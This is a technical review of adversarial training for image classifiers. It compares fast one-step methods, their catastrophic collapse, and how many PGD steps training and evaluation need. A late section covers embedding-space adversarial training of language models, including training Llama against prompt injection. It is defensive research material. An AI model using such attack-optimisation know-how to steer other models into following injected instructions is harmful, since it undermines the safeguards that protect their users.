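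Perturbation length therefore can't fully explain the collapse. The gradient step is as long as in plain FGSM, and the noise doesn't improve the linear approximation for a given network. But training with the noise produces a different network, whose loss surface looked smooth at the end of training, much like that of a network trained with an explicit linearity penalty. One plausible reason is that the training points now scatter over a wide region, so a narrow dip in the loss at one distance no longer lowers the training loss much.

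N-FGSM takes as long as FGSM-RS, and over three seeds per setting it matched or beat GradAlign, a linearity penalty that takes three times as long. N-FGSM also reached 36.98% robust accuracy on the 200-epoch schedule on which FGSM-RS failed.

It failed at larger radii and on other data. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, found that on a 200-epoch schedule it collapsed at radii of 18/255 and above on CIFAR-10, and 8/255 and above on SVHN. Architecture also matters. At 26/255 on a 30-epoch schedule, a ResNet-18 kept 10.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a larger wide residual network averaged 3.31% because some runs collapsed.

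### A step that depends on the curvature

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, estimates how far the attack can go before the loss starts to fall. Suppose the loss rises at rate s where the attack starts, and at rate s′ after a distance r along the sign of the gradient. If the loss is a parabola along this line, its peak is at distance

r / (1 − s′/s)

For example, if the slope has halved after a distance of 0.02 (about 5/255), the peak is at 0.04. If the slope hasn't changed, the loss is linear and has no peak, so the attack should take the longest step allowed.

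In terms of the gradients, s is the sum of the absolute entries of the first gradient g, and s′ is p·g′, where p = sign(g) and g′ is the gradient at the perturbed image. SORA sets the step limit to

α* = min( 2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v) )

where v is a running average of p·g′ / Σ|gᵢ| over recent batches. If v reaches 1, the limit is 2ε. The attack starts at a random point of the ball and draws a separate step for each pixel, uniformly between 0 and α*. It clips the result to the pixel range but not to the ball.

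For a two-class linear classifier with a nearly linear loss, v stays close to 1 and the limit is 2ε. The average step is then ε, so the margin falls on average as much as it does under FGSM. At ε = 8/255, the limit drops below 2ε only when v falls below about 0.68.

The second gradient takes almost no extra computation, because the weight update already runs a backward pass on the perturbed image, and extending that pass by one layer gives the input gradient. It comes too late to correct the attack on the same batch, so SORA uses it for the next batch. SORA therefore applies the same step limit to all images, including those whose loss is much more curved than average.

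On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SORA's curvature-based limit stayed at its maximum for almost all of training. It therefore had little effect, and any benefit over FGSM-RS must come mainly from the random step sizes and the lack of clipping. But on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images of tissue, removing the limit lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random step sizes lowered it only to 45.35%.

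Under AutoAttack at the same radius, SORA reached 35.54% accuracy on PathMNIST, against 1.90% for N-FGSM. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet-100, where SORA reached 18.56% and N-FGSM 15.52%. These are single figures, reported without the spread between runs. Teymourian and colleagues kept SORA's settings fixed across datasets and gave each competing method the best single configuration from earlier work. They also searched for better settings for the competing methods, but found none that worked on PathMNIST without a large loss elsewhere.

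Of the methods that change the step, SORA comes closest to improving the inner maximisation, because it avoids overshooting by stopping near the peak of the loss. It still moves along the sign of one gradient, so it can't help when that gradient points the wrong way.

### Penalising a loss that is not linear

The remedies so far change the attack and leave the network free to bend its loss. GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss:

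λ · ( 1 − cos( ∇ₓℓ(x), ∇ₓℓ(x + η) ) )

with η drawn uniformly from the ball. This is one minus the gradient alignment of the image, so the penalty is zero when the gradient keeps its direction. A two-class linear classifier always satisfies this, and GradAlign would not change its training at all. In a deep network, the penalty pushes the weights towards a loss on which the full-length FGSM step is accurate.

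The penalty slows training, which took about three times as long as with FGSM alone. The penalty contains an input gradient, so computing its gradient with respect to the weights requires differentiating through a backward pass (double backpropagation).

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested GradAlign with five seeds at every perturbation size that is a multiple of 1/255, up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and 12/255 on SVHN, and training never collapsed. It also didn't collapse in additional CIFAR-10 runs at 24/255 and 32/255, or when training lasted as many as 200 epochs. Adding the GradAlign penalty to two-step PGD training prevented the collapses that otherwise occur at 16/255.

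Later users had more trouble with GradAlign. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that it performed poorly above 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and erratically on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes. They think better settings should exist but could not find them, and de Jorge and colleagues also struggled to tune it. In Pan and Yao's benchmark on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, GradAlign was slower than multi-step PGD training, taking 35,944 seconds compared with 28,575.

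ELLE, from Abad Rocamora and colleagues, avoids double backpropagation by comparing loss values instead of gradients. It draws two random points a and b from the ball and a third point c, a fraction t of the way from a to b, and penalises the squared difference between the loss at c and the weighted average of the losses at a and b:

λ · ( ℓ(c) − (1 − t) ℓ(a) − t ℓ(b) )²

ELLE requires three more forward passes and extra memory. On CIFAR-10, a full training run took 6.29 minutes with ELLE, 5.06 with plain FGSM and 15.89 with GradAlign.

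ELLE's condition is stricter than one-step training requires. The logistic loss of a linear classifier is curved, so ELLE penalises it even though FGSM is exact there. GradAlign does not, because the gradient changes only in length, not direction. An adaptive version, ELLE-A, reduces how much the penalty interferes with training. It starts with λ at zero, raises it to its full value when the error is more than two standard deviations above its average so far, and then lets it decay.

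Accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, after 30 epochs with a ResNet-18, was as follows:

| Training | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 44.66% | 17.46% |
| ELLE | 42.78% | 18.28% |
| ELLE-A | 44.32% | 18.03% |
| Ten-step PGD | 46.95% | 24.77% |

N-FGSM reached 20.59% at 16/255 in the same paper, more than any of the linearity penalties. Keeping the loss linear makes one step more accurate but restricts what the network can learn, and noise seems to have kept the network robust at that radius with less restriction. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) found in experiments on a simple network that high local linearity seemed sufficient but not necessary to prevent the collapse.

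ELLE did better where N-FGSM failed. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested it at radii up to 26/255 with three seeds and saw no collapse on either the short or the long schedule. On the wide residual network at 26/255, adding ELLE-A to N-FGSM raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 3.31% to 12.22%, close to the 14.61% reached by ten-step PGD training.

ELLE then failed in the Pan and Yao benchmark at only 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 averaged 32.46% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce these figures. Accuracy under fifty-step PGD averaged 47.19%, so PGD missed most of the damage. ELLE tests linearity only at random points and can miss curvature at the corners, which may be why its penalty didn't prevent the bad run. The benchmark used its own implementation of ELLE and a different training recipe, so this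 result doesn't show that ELLE fails in its original setting.

### Bounding what any perturbation can do

*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) uses interval bound propagation, a technique from methods that prove a network robust. It computes lower and upper limits on every unit's value, layer by layer, given that each pixel may change by up to ε. In the first layer, a unit with weights w can change by at most ε Σ|wᵢ|, the same result as for a linear model.

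After that, the limits become loose, because the method doesn't track how units vary together. Suppose two units both equal x and the output is their difference. The output is always zero, but the method uses only the fact that each unit lies within ε of its clean value, so it allows any output from −2ε to 2ε. The resulting loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas an attack gives a lower bound.

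De Palma and colleagues combined the two losses and trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs. With a suitable weight on the bound, FGSM training no longer collapsed at radius 8/255 or 24/255. Computing the bound takes about two extra forward passes. They also devised ForwAbs, a penalty that takes only one. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, removes the ReLUs and measures how far the outputs could then move. ForwAbs also prevented the collapse at both radii.

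Certified training techniques combined with N-FGSM at 24/255 outperformed five-step PGD training over five repetitions and took less time. At 8/255, the combination that gave the tightest bounds somewhat reduced robustness in the FGSM experiments.

These penalties limit how much the scores can change anywhere in the ball, including at points the attack never reaches. They don't improve the attack, but they mean that directing FGSM to a harmless corner does little to lower the training objective. However, a loose bound also penalises networks whose true worst-case loss is low.

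### Noticing and undoing a collapse

The simplest response to a collapse is to use weights saved before it. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, this gave FGSM-RS with a step of 16/255 a robust accuracy of 40.38%, slightly higher than plain FGSM's before its collapse. Clean accuracy was only about 71% in both cases because training had stopped early. At a perturbation radius of 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 22.24% robust accuracy from FGSM-RS this way, compared with 30.65% from ten-step PGD.

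With a warning signal, training could be adjusted instead of stopped. Teymourian and colleagues propose PertAlign, the cosine between two input gradients that SORA already computes, one at the point where the attack starts and one at the point where it ends. The cosine is 1 for a two-class linear classifier.

PertAlign is evaluated at the point that matters for overshooting. In the earlier overshoot example with 3,072 pixels, which gradient alignment did not detect, PertAlign would be −1. It would still not detect the wrong-direction example. In a real FGSM run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign and gradient alignment began to fall at the same batch, while ELLE's error measure reacted later. In practice, PertAlign's advantage over gradient alignment is therefore mostly that it takes less computation.

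The regulariser AAER penalises adversarial examples that have a lower loss than their clean originals. This removes one way a bad attack can lower the training loss, but it doesn't make the attack better. On the 200-epoch schedule, AAER raised the robust accuracy of FGSM-RS from 0.00% to 36.05% over three seeds, but that of N-FGSM only from 36.98% to 37.38%. Teymourian and colleagues tested AAER on PathMNIST, where it reached only 1.89% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

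Pan instead lets the collapse begin and then resets the weights to their running average, which may still be robust. After each epoch, the procedure measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the running average replaces the current weights. Resets must be at least three epochs apart, and a run may have at most five resets.

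The threshold is based on observed runs. Over 600 healthy epochs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first bad epoch of every collapse it fell at least 9.6 points below. With a threshold of 8 points, one seed finished at 50.61% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the same seed finished at 7.94%, because the reset came one epoch later, when the average was already damaged. The check takes 10,000 gradient computations per epoch, about a tenth of what an epoch of FGSM training requires, but many training recipes already run it to choose a checkpoint.

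The reset works only when combined with a suitable training method, and plain FGSM reached only 38.34% with it. Pan therefore uses a different loss, which is the cross-entropy on the clean image plus two penalties on how far a one-step attack moves the scores. One penalty is the squared change for each image, and the other is the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix of changes for the whole batch.

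At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this combination averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack over four seeds. Without the reset, two of the four runs collapsed. On CIFAR-100 it averaged 27.15%, also over four seeds, which is 0.25 points above multi-step PGD training with weight averaging, with about half the computation. But the reset never triggered in the CIFAR-100 runs, so that result comes entirely from the loss and its penalties. Pan also tuned the penalty weights for each dataset and took the multi-step figure from existing benchmark runs, so the small lead may partly reflect the tuning.

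Four successful runs are limited evidence of reliability. Pan notes that they are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The check can also miss a collapse. In one run without the reset, accuracy on the held-out images stayed high while robustness on the test set disappeared.

### The remedies under one protocol

Pan and Yao trained most of these methods for 100 epochs at 8/255, with three seeds and the same architecture for each dataset. Pan used the same protocol, but with four seeds on the CIFAR datasets and three on Tiny-ImageNet. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack with its standard deviation and training time on CIFAR-10. SORA was not among the methods.

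| Training | Minutes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 33 | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 16.62 ± 0.54 | 14.87 ± 3.77 |
| FGSM-RS | 32 | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 16.33 ± 0.67 |
| N-FGSM | 32 | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 24.86 ± 0.46 | 18.79 ± 0.08 |
| N-FGSM with AAER | 31 | 47.38 ± 0.18 | 22.74 ± 1.17 | 8.74 ± 11.65 |
| ELLE | 49 | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 21.21 ± 2.37 | 18.81 ± 0.21 |
| GradAlign | 94 | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 25.37 ± 0.14 | 17.87 ± 0.19 |
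| Pan's penalties with reset | 63 | 50.45 ± 0.20 | 27.15 ± 0.04 | 20.47 ± 0.11 |
| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | 117 | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 |

The protocol makes plain FGSM look better than it is, because it averages the weights over time and keeps the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy under PGD. A run can therefore collapse halfway through and still produce a moderately robust model. The same safeguards help every method in the table, but FGSM-RS, ELLE and AAER still varied widely between seeds on at least one dataset.

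Among the simple remedies, N-FGSM offers the best balance of robustness and compute. It takes no more compute than FGSM, came within about half a point of GradAlign on both CIFAR datasets and beat it on Tiny-ImageNet. Someone training at 8/255 on data like these has little reason to spend extra compute on an explicit linearity penalty. This may not carry over to new data, since N-FGSM lost almost all its robustness on PathMNIST at the same radius.

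## What do more attack steps buy in deep networks, and how many are enough?

For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation is a corner of the max-norm ball, and one gradient-sign step finds it. In a deep network, a corner is still good enough for training, but one step often picks a bad one. The clearest evidence is the earlier experiment in which Andriushchenko and Flammarion moved every PGD-10 (ten-step PGD) perturbation to a corner. Training on these corners produced networks as robust as those from ordinary PGD-10 training, whereas FGSM training collapsed. FGSM and the modified PGD both return corners of the same ball, so the difference in robustness comes entirely from which corners they find.

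### How good is PGD's answer?

On a two-class linear classifier, every PGD run with enough steps ends at the same corner of the perturbation ball. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD 100,000 times per image on deep networks, the runs reached similar losses but ended about as far apart as random points in the ball. For CIFAR-10, that is a Euclidean distance of roughly 45ε. The angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees.

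They also measured the loss along straight lines between end points. It dipped by a constant factor in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. This suggests many separate peaks of similar height, with fairly high ground between them. An attack doesn't need to find one particular peak, which may be why a moderate number of steps works well. In their plots, the loss levelled off after a small number of iterations.

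Some of the perturbations PGD found had a negative inner product with the gradient at the clean image. Under the linear approximation, these perturbations should lower the loss, yet they produced a high loss. FGSM cannot produce such a perturbation, because its perturbation has the largest possible inner product with the clean gradient within the ball. The overall correlation with the clean gradient also weakened as the perturbations grew, so that gradient is less useful for choosing a perturbation at larger radii.

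As Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, the clustered losses don't rule out an isolated, much higher maximum. The earlier wrong-direction example with 3,072 pixels has such a maximum, but practically no random start leads to it, so all 100,000 runs would end at the same lower loss.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" conjectures that no attack relying only on gradients will find much higher losses than PGD does. It compares this limit on attackers to the assumption in cryptography that an attacker has limited computing power. AutoAttack later reduced the accuracy of the paper's CIFAR-10 network to three percentage points below its accuracy under PGD, which suggests that PGD missed some harmful perturbations but not many.

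### Two steps can be too few

A second step lets the attack correct the first. Two steps are nearly enough on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where PGD-2 training reached 48.43% robust accuracy and PGD-10 training reached 50.04% in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs. At 16/255, PGD-2 training collapsed with some seeds. It was also unreliable on SVHN at 12/255, where it averaged 14.30% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 13.34 points, while PGD-10 training reached 38.32%.

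De Jorge and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with three seeds per radius. PGD-2 training was stable up to 12/255. At 14/255 it averaged 22.89% with a standard deviation of 15.26, which is consistent with one of the three runs collapsing. At 16/255 it averaged 9.60% with a standard deviation of 13.37, which is consistent with two collapsing. PGD-10 training did not collapse at any of these radii.

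The safe range for two steps also depends on the rest of the training recipe. Qin and colleagues saw two-step training collapse in their experiments. Andriushchenko and Flammarion avoided this at 8/255, and they think their learning-rate schedule helped by acting as a kind of early stopping.

The size of the steps and the starting point matter too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared three versions of PGD-2 training at 8/255. The last column gives the average fall in the margin of a two-class linear classifier, as a share of the largest possible fall:

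| Start | Step size | Robust accuracy | Linear margin fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | ε/2 | 48.43% | 100% |
| Random | ε/2 | 45.06% | 75% |
| Random | ε | 48.07% | 100% |

Two steps of ε/2 can reach a corner of the ball from its centre, but they can't move a pixel all the way across if it starts on the wrong side. The linear calculation therefore correctly predicts which version does worst on the deep network. A badly chosen step size can lower robust accuracy by more than an extra step raises it. The three-step baseline reported with *You Only Propagate Once*, another fast training method, reached only 32.51% against a weaker test attack, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that its step size was the cause.

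Spreading the steps over several weight updates isn't a substitute either. "Free" adversarial training repeats each batch, here eight times, and takes one attack step and one weight update each time. At 16/255 it collapsed to 0.00%. Because the weights change after every attack step, later steps can't correct the attack against the same weights.

### The gap grows with the radius

De Jorge and colleagues trained networks at a range of radii and tested each at its training radius with PGD-50-10. The last column is the lead of PGD-10 over N-FGSM, the one-step method with strong noise and no clipping:

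| ε | N-FGSM | PGD-2 | PGD-10 | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79.43% | 79.55% | 79.47% | 0.04 |
| 4/255 | 67.09% | 67.62% | 68.29% | 1.20 |
| 8/255 | 48.12% | 49.58% | 51.33% | 3.21 |
| 12/255 | 36.43% | 38.13% | 39.93% | 3.50 |
| 16/255 | 27.67% | 9.60% | 32.22% | 4.55 |

At 2/255, the extra steps don't improve robustness. At 16/255, a model trained with PGD-10 correctly classifies about a sixth more test images under attack than one trained with N-FGSM. The lead over FGSM-RS is larger. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs at 16/255, it was about 8 points when both methods stopped early. PGD-10 improved further when it ran to the end, which widens the gap between the methods' best results to 11 points.

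Curvature explains the growing gap better than the size of the perturbation space does, because curvature makes a single step less reliable as the radius grows. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that the gap grows because the space of possible perturbations grows quickly with the radius and more steps can explore it better. But size alone can't be the reason, since one step is exact for a linear classifier in a ball of any size.

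Each weight update requires 2 gradient computations with N-FGSM, 3 with PGD-2 and 11 with PGD-10. At a radius of 8/255, PGD-2 adds 1.46 points of robust accuracy over N-FGSM with one more gradient, and PGD-10 adds another 1.75 points with eight more. Two steps are therefore efficient at this radius, but they become risky above 12/255.

A one-step method can also gain robustness by training at a larger radius than the one it is tested at. N-FGSM trained at 12/255 and tested at 8/255 reached 50.23% robust accuracy, close to the 51.33% of PGD-10 trained at 8/255. But its clean accuracy was 71.46%, compared with 80.71% for PGD-10. At roughly equal robustness, the extra steps add about nine points of clean accuracy.

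There is less evidence about training with more than ten steps. *TAET* (2025), which studies datasets with few examples of some classes, reports that going from five steps to ten raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 19.77% to 31.17% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.86% to 74.25%. Accuracy under FGSM and one other attack peaked at 30 steps. An epoch took 54 seconds with five steps, 85 with ten, 208 with 30 and 270 with 40, which is about 6.2 seconds per step plus a fixed 23 seconds. The paper settles on ten steps as a compromise. The gain from five steps to ten is 11.4 points, more than twice the largest lead of PGD-10 over N-FGSM in the table above, so it may depend on the unusual data or the step size, and it would be unwise to expect it elsewhere.

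More attack steps also don't prevent ordinary overfitting. In long runs, PGD-10 and N-FGSM training both end with higher robust accuracy on the training images than on test images.

### What theory guarantees for PGD training

Earlier convergence proofs for adversarial training of non-linear networks guarantee a low loss under the attack used in training, but they don't show that the attack is effective. Mianjy and Arora's *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (2023) also analyses the PGD attack itself.

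The network has one hidden layer of m units with weights W. Each unit applies a leaky ReLU, which keeps positive values and multiplies negative ones by a constant c between 0 and 1. The activation is an ordinary ReLU when c = 0, and the whole network is linear when c = 1. Training changes only W, while the output weights stay fixed at +κ or −κ. The perturbation ball is Euclidean, and PGD follows the gradient itself, not its signs.

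Mianjy and Arora update the weights with the usual logistic loss but have the attack maximise a "reflected" loss, −log(1 + eᵐ), where m is the margin. The logistic loss is an upper bound on the error count (up to a constant factor), and raising an upper bound doesn't necessarily cause an error. The reflected loss is a lower bound. Both losses fall as the margin grows, so they share the same worst perturbation, but their slopes differ. At a margin of 5, the slope is −0.007 for the logistic loss and −0.993 for the reflected loss, so PGD on the reflected loss takes useful steps even on confidently classified examples. With gradient-sign steps, the change would make no difference, apart from rounding. In their experiments, reflecting the loss had no significant effect on the trained models' test performance.

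The guarantee for the attack concerns the quantity 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is above ½ exactly when the network is wrong. Suppose a sufficiently strong attack exists. After K small enough steps of size α, PGD finds a perturbation where this quantity is at least

½ · (its value under the strong attack) − 2ε²/(αK)

The second term vanishes as K grows, but the factor of ½ remains. If the strong attack flips the label, PGD is guaranteed to push the margin below ln 3 (about 1.1), but not necessarily below zero. For a fixed step size, the number of steps needed for a given precision grows with ε², so doubling the radius quadruples the number of steps. This scaling, at least, agrees with the experiments on which radii need more steps.

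For the training result, Mianjy and Arora assume that some linear classifier separates the data with a Euclidean margin γ larger than the radius ε. Training then reaches any target error within a number of weight updates that grows as 1/(γ − ε)². The result holds for any network width and any bounded starting weights, which earlier proofs did not allow. They acknowledge that such data doesn't need a non-linear network.

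The phrase "sufficiently strong" limits the theorem in a less obvious way. With W scaled to length 1, the theorem applies only to attacks that reach a margin of −2ε(1 − c)κ√m or lower, where m is again the number of units. A perturbation of length ε can change this network's output by at most εκ√m, so if c is below ½, an attack can reach the required margin only if the clean margin was already negative. With a common choice such as c = 0.01, the guarantee covers only examples that the network gets wrong without any attack.

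As c approaches 1, this restriction disappears, and at c = 1 the theorem covers every successful attack. The network is then linear, so one step of length ε along the gradient direction is exact, although the theorem still requires many small steps. The theory is therefore strongest where extra steps are least necessary, and we can't use it to choose the number of steps for a real network.

### Step counts in current image models

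Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 usually uses ten attack steps. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, call a ten-step attack common practice and estimate that an update with it takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Such an update computes eleven gradients instead of one, but the attack steps don't need gradients for the weights, which probably explains why the estimate is lower than eleven. *Robust Alignment* (2026) also lists ten steps of 2/255 at radius 8/255 among its common settings. Ten such steps can move a pixel by up to 20/255, while the ball is 16/255 wide, so eight steps are enough to cross it from any starting point.

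Bartoldson and colleagues' best model used this attack and reached 73.71% under AutoAttack. It still ranks first by best-known robust accuracy in the 2026 version of RobustBench. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 robust models in this CIFAR-10 track, the latest from 2024.

The seven-step model of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% on the same leaderboard. Three more attack steps can't account for most of a 30-point improvement. The newer model also has a much larger network, a different training loss and 300 million synthetic training images. Bartoldson and colleagues derived scaling laws for network size, data quantity and data quality, but they kept the attack at ten steps, so the laws don't show whether more steps would help at that scale.

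A stronger attack may also eventually stop being useful because it changes images so much that people can no longer clearly recognise the labelled class. AutoAttack fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' best model on 2,629 test images, and they judged 727 of the perturbed images invalid for this reason. Their preliminary results suggest that training attacks can create such images too, in which case finding a higher loss means training the network on a wrong label.

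Training on ImageNet often uses fewer steps. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) studies four high-performing robust classifiers, including the large ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L networks, all trained with three-step PGD. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) also uses three steps, under the Euclidean norm, each of length 2ε/3, so their total length equals the diameter of the ball. Smaller radii and the amount of computation needed to train on ImageNet probably favour this choice. Even plain FGSM didn't collapse at a radius of 4/255 in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ImageNet runs.

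*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) used only two attack steps to harden InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a model that takes images and text, to keep training efficient on four graphics processors. Each step was 2/255, and the highlighted model was trained at radius 12, apparently on the 0 to 255 scale. Starting from the clean image, the attack could therefore move a pixel by at most 4/255, a third of the allowed distance. For a linear model, this would be equivalent to training at a radius of 4/255. Such a run may still produce a useful model, but its nominal radius overstates the strength of the attack used in training.

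### Language models

Text consists of tokens, which an attacker can't change by small amounts. Attacks such as GCG, which uses gradients to search for harmful token substitutions, take a lot of computation to run before every weight update. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason for attacking the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Xhonneux and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024, and a later method, MixAT, adds some token-level attacks with a similar running time.

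PGD works much the same way on embeddings as on pixels, and uses a similar number of steps. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) trained GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, against a ten-step attack. The attack could move each token's embedding by a Euclidean distance of at most 5% to 10% of the average embedding length.

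*SecPO* (2026) directly compares step counts in training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model processes. For each training example, the attack optimised ten extra embeddings to make the model more likely to follow the injected instruction. Training with ten steps led to a lower attack success rate than training with five, for all three places where the embeddings could go.

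In that comparison, the benefit of more steps may come from a better search, a larger perturbation, or both. The attack embeddings start from common words such as "the" and "and", and the optimiser moves each coordinate by roughly the learning rate at every step, so ten steps can move them about twice as far as five. In image training, a fixed radius usually separates the two effects by limiting the size of the perturbation, however many steps are taken.

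### Steps for evaluation

A weak attack does less harm in training than in testing. If the attack misses a harmful perturbation in one training epoch, it runs on the same image again in the next, and training on a moderately good perturbation still improves the weights. In testing, an image is wrongly counted as robust after a single miss.

Durgule recorded the step at which a model first misclassified each image during a twenty-step attack. An ordinarily trained model misclassified the images after the first update. For a model adversarially trained at the test radius of 0.1, the failures were spread throughout the attack, and a test that stopped after five steps would have counted every later failure as a success for the defence. The average loss curves of the adversarially trained models looked much alike, so a levelling curve doesn't reliably show that further steps would cause no new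 failures. On a network that has collapsed, a short test can be completely wrong, as Pan's three-step attack was.

On a healthy network, adding more steps eventually makes little difference. *MemLoss* (2025) tested a robust CIFAR-10 model with 40, 200 and 500 PGD steps and measured accuracies of 52.23%, 52.13% and 52.10%. Going from 40 to 500 steps changed the result for about 13 images in 10,000. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing framework, uses 100 steps of 2/255 by default, ten times the usual number in training.

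When adding steps no longer lowers accuracy, a different attack may still lower it. Bartoldson and colleagues report that accuracy is about one point higher under forty-step PGD than under AutoAttack. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that the difference on ImageNet is usually less than 1%. The gap was wider for Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign model at 8/255, whose accuracy fell from 47.58% under PGD-50-10 to 44.54% under AutoAttack. They trained in half precision but ran all their tests in single precision, because coarser rounding can spoil the attack's gradients and make a network look more robust.

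Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness when a defence interferes with gradients. MeanSparse adds an operation to the trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues, and RobustBench lists the modified network's accuracy under AutoAttack as 75.28%, compared with 73.71% for the original. When the attack replaced the gradient of that operation with a smoother approximation, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's.
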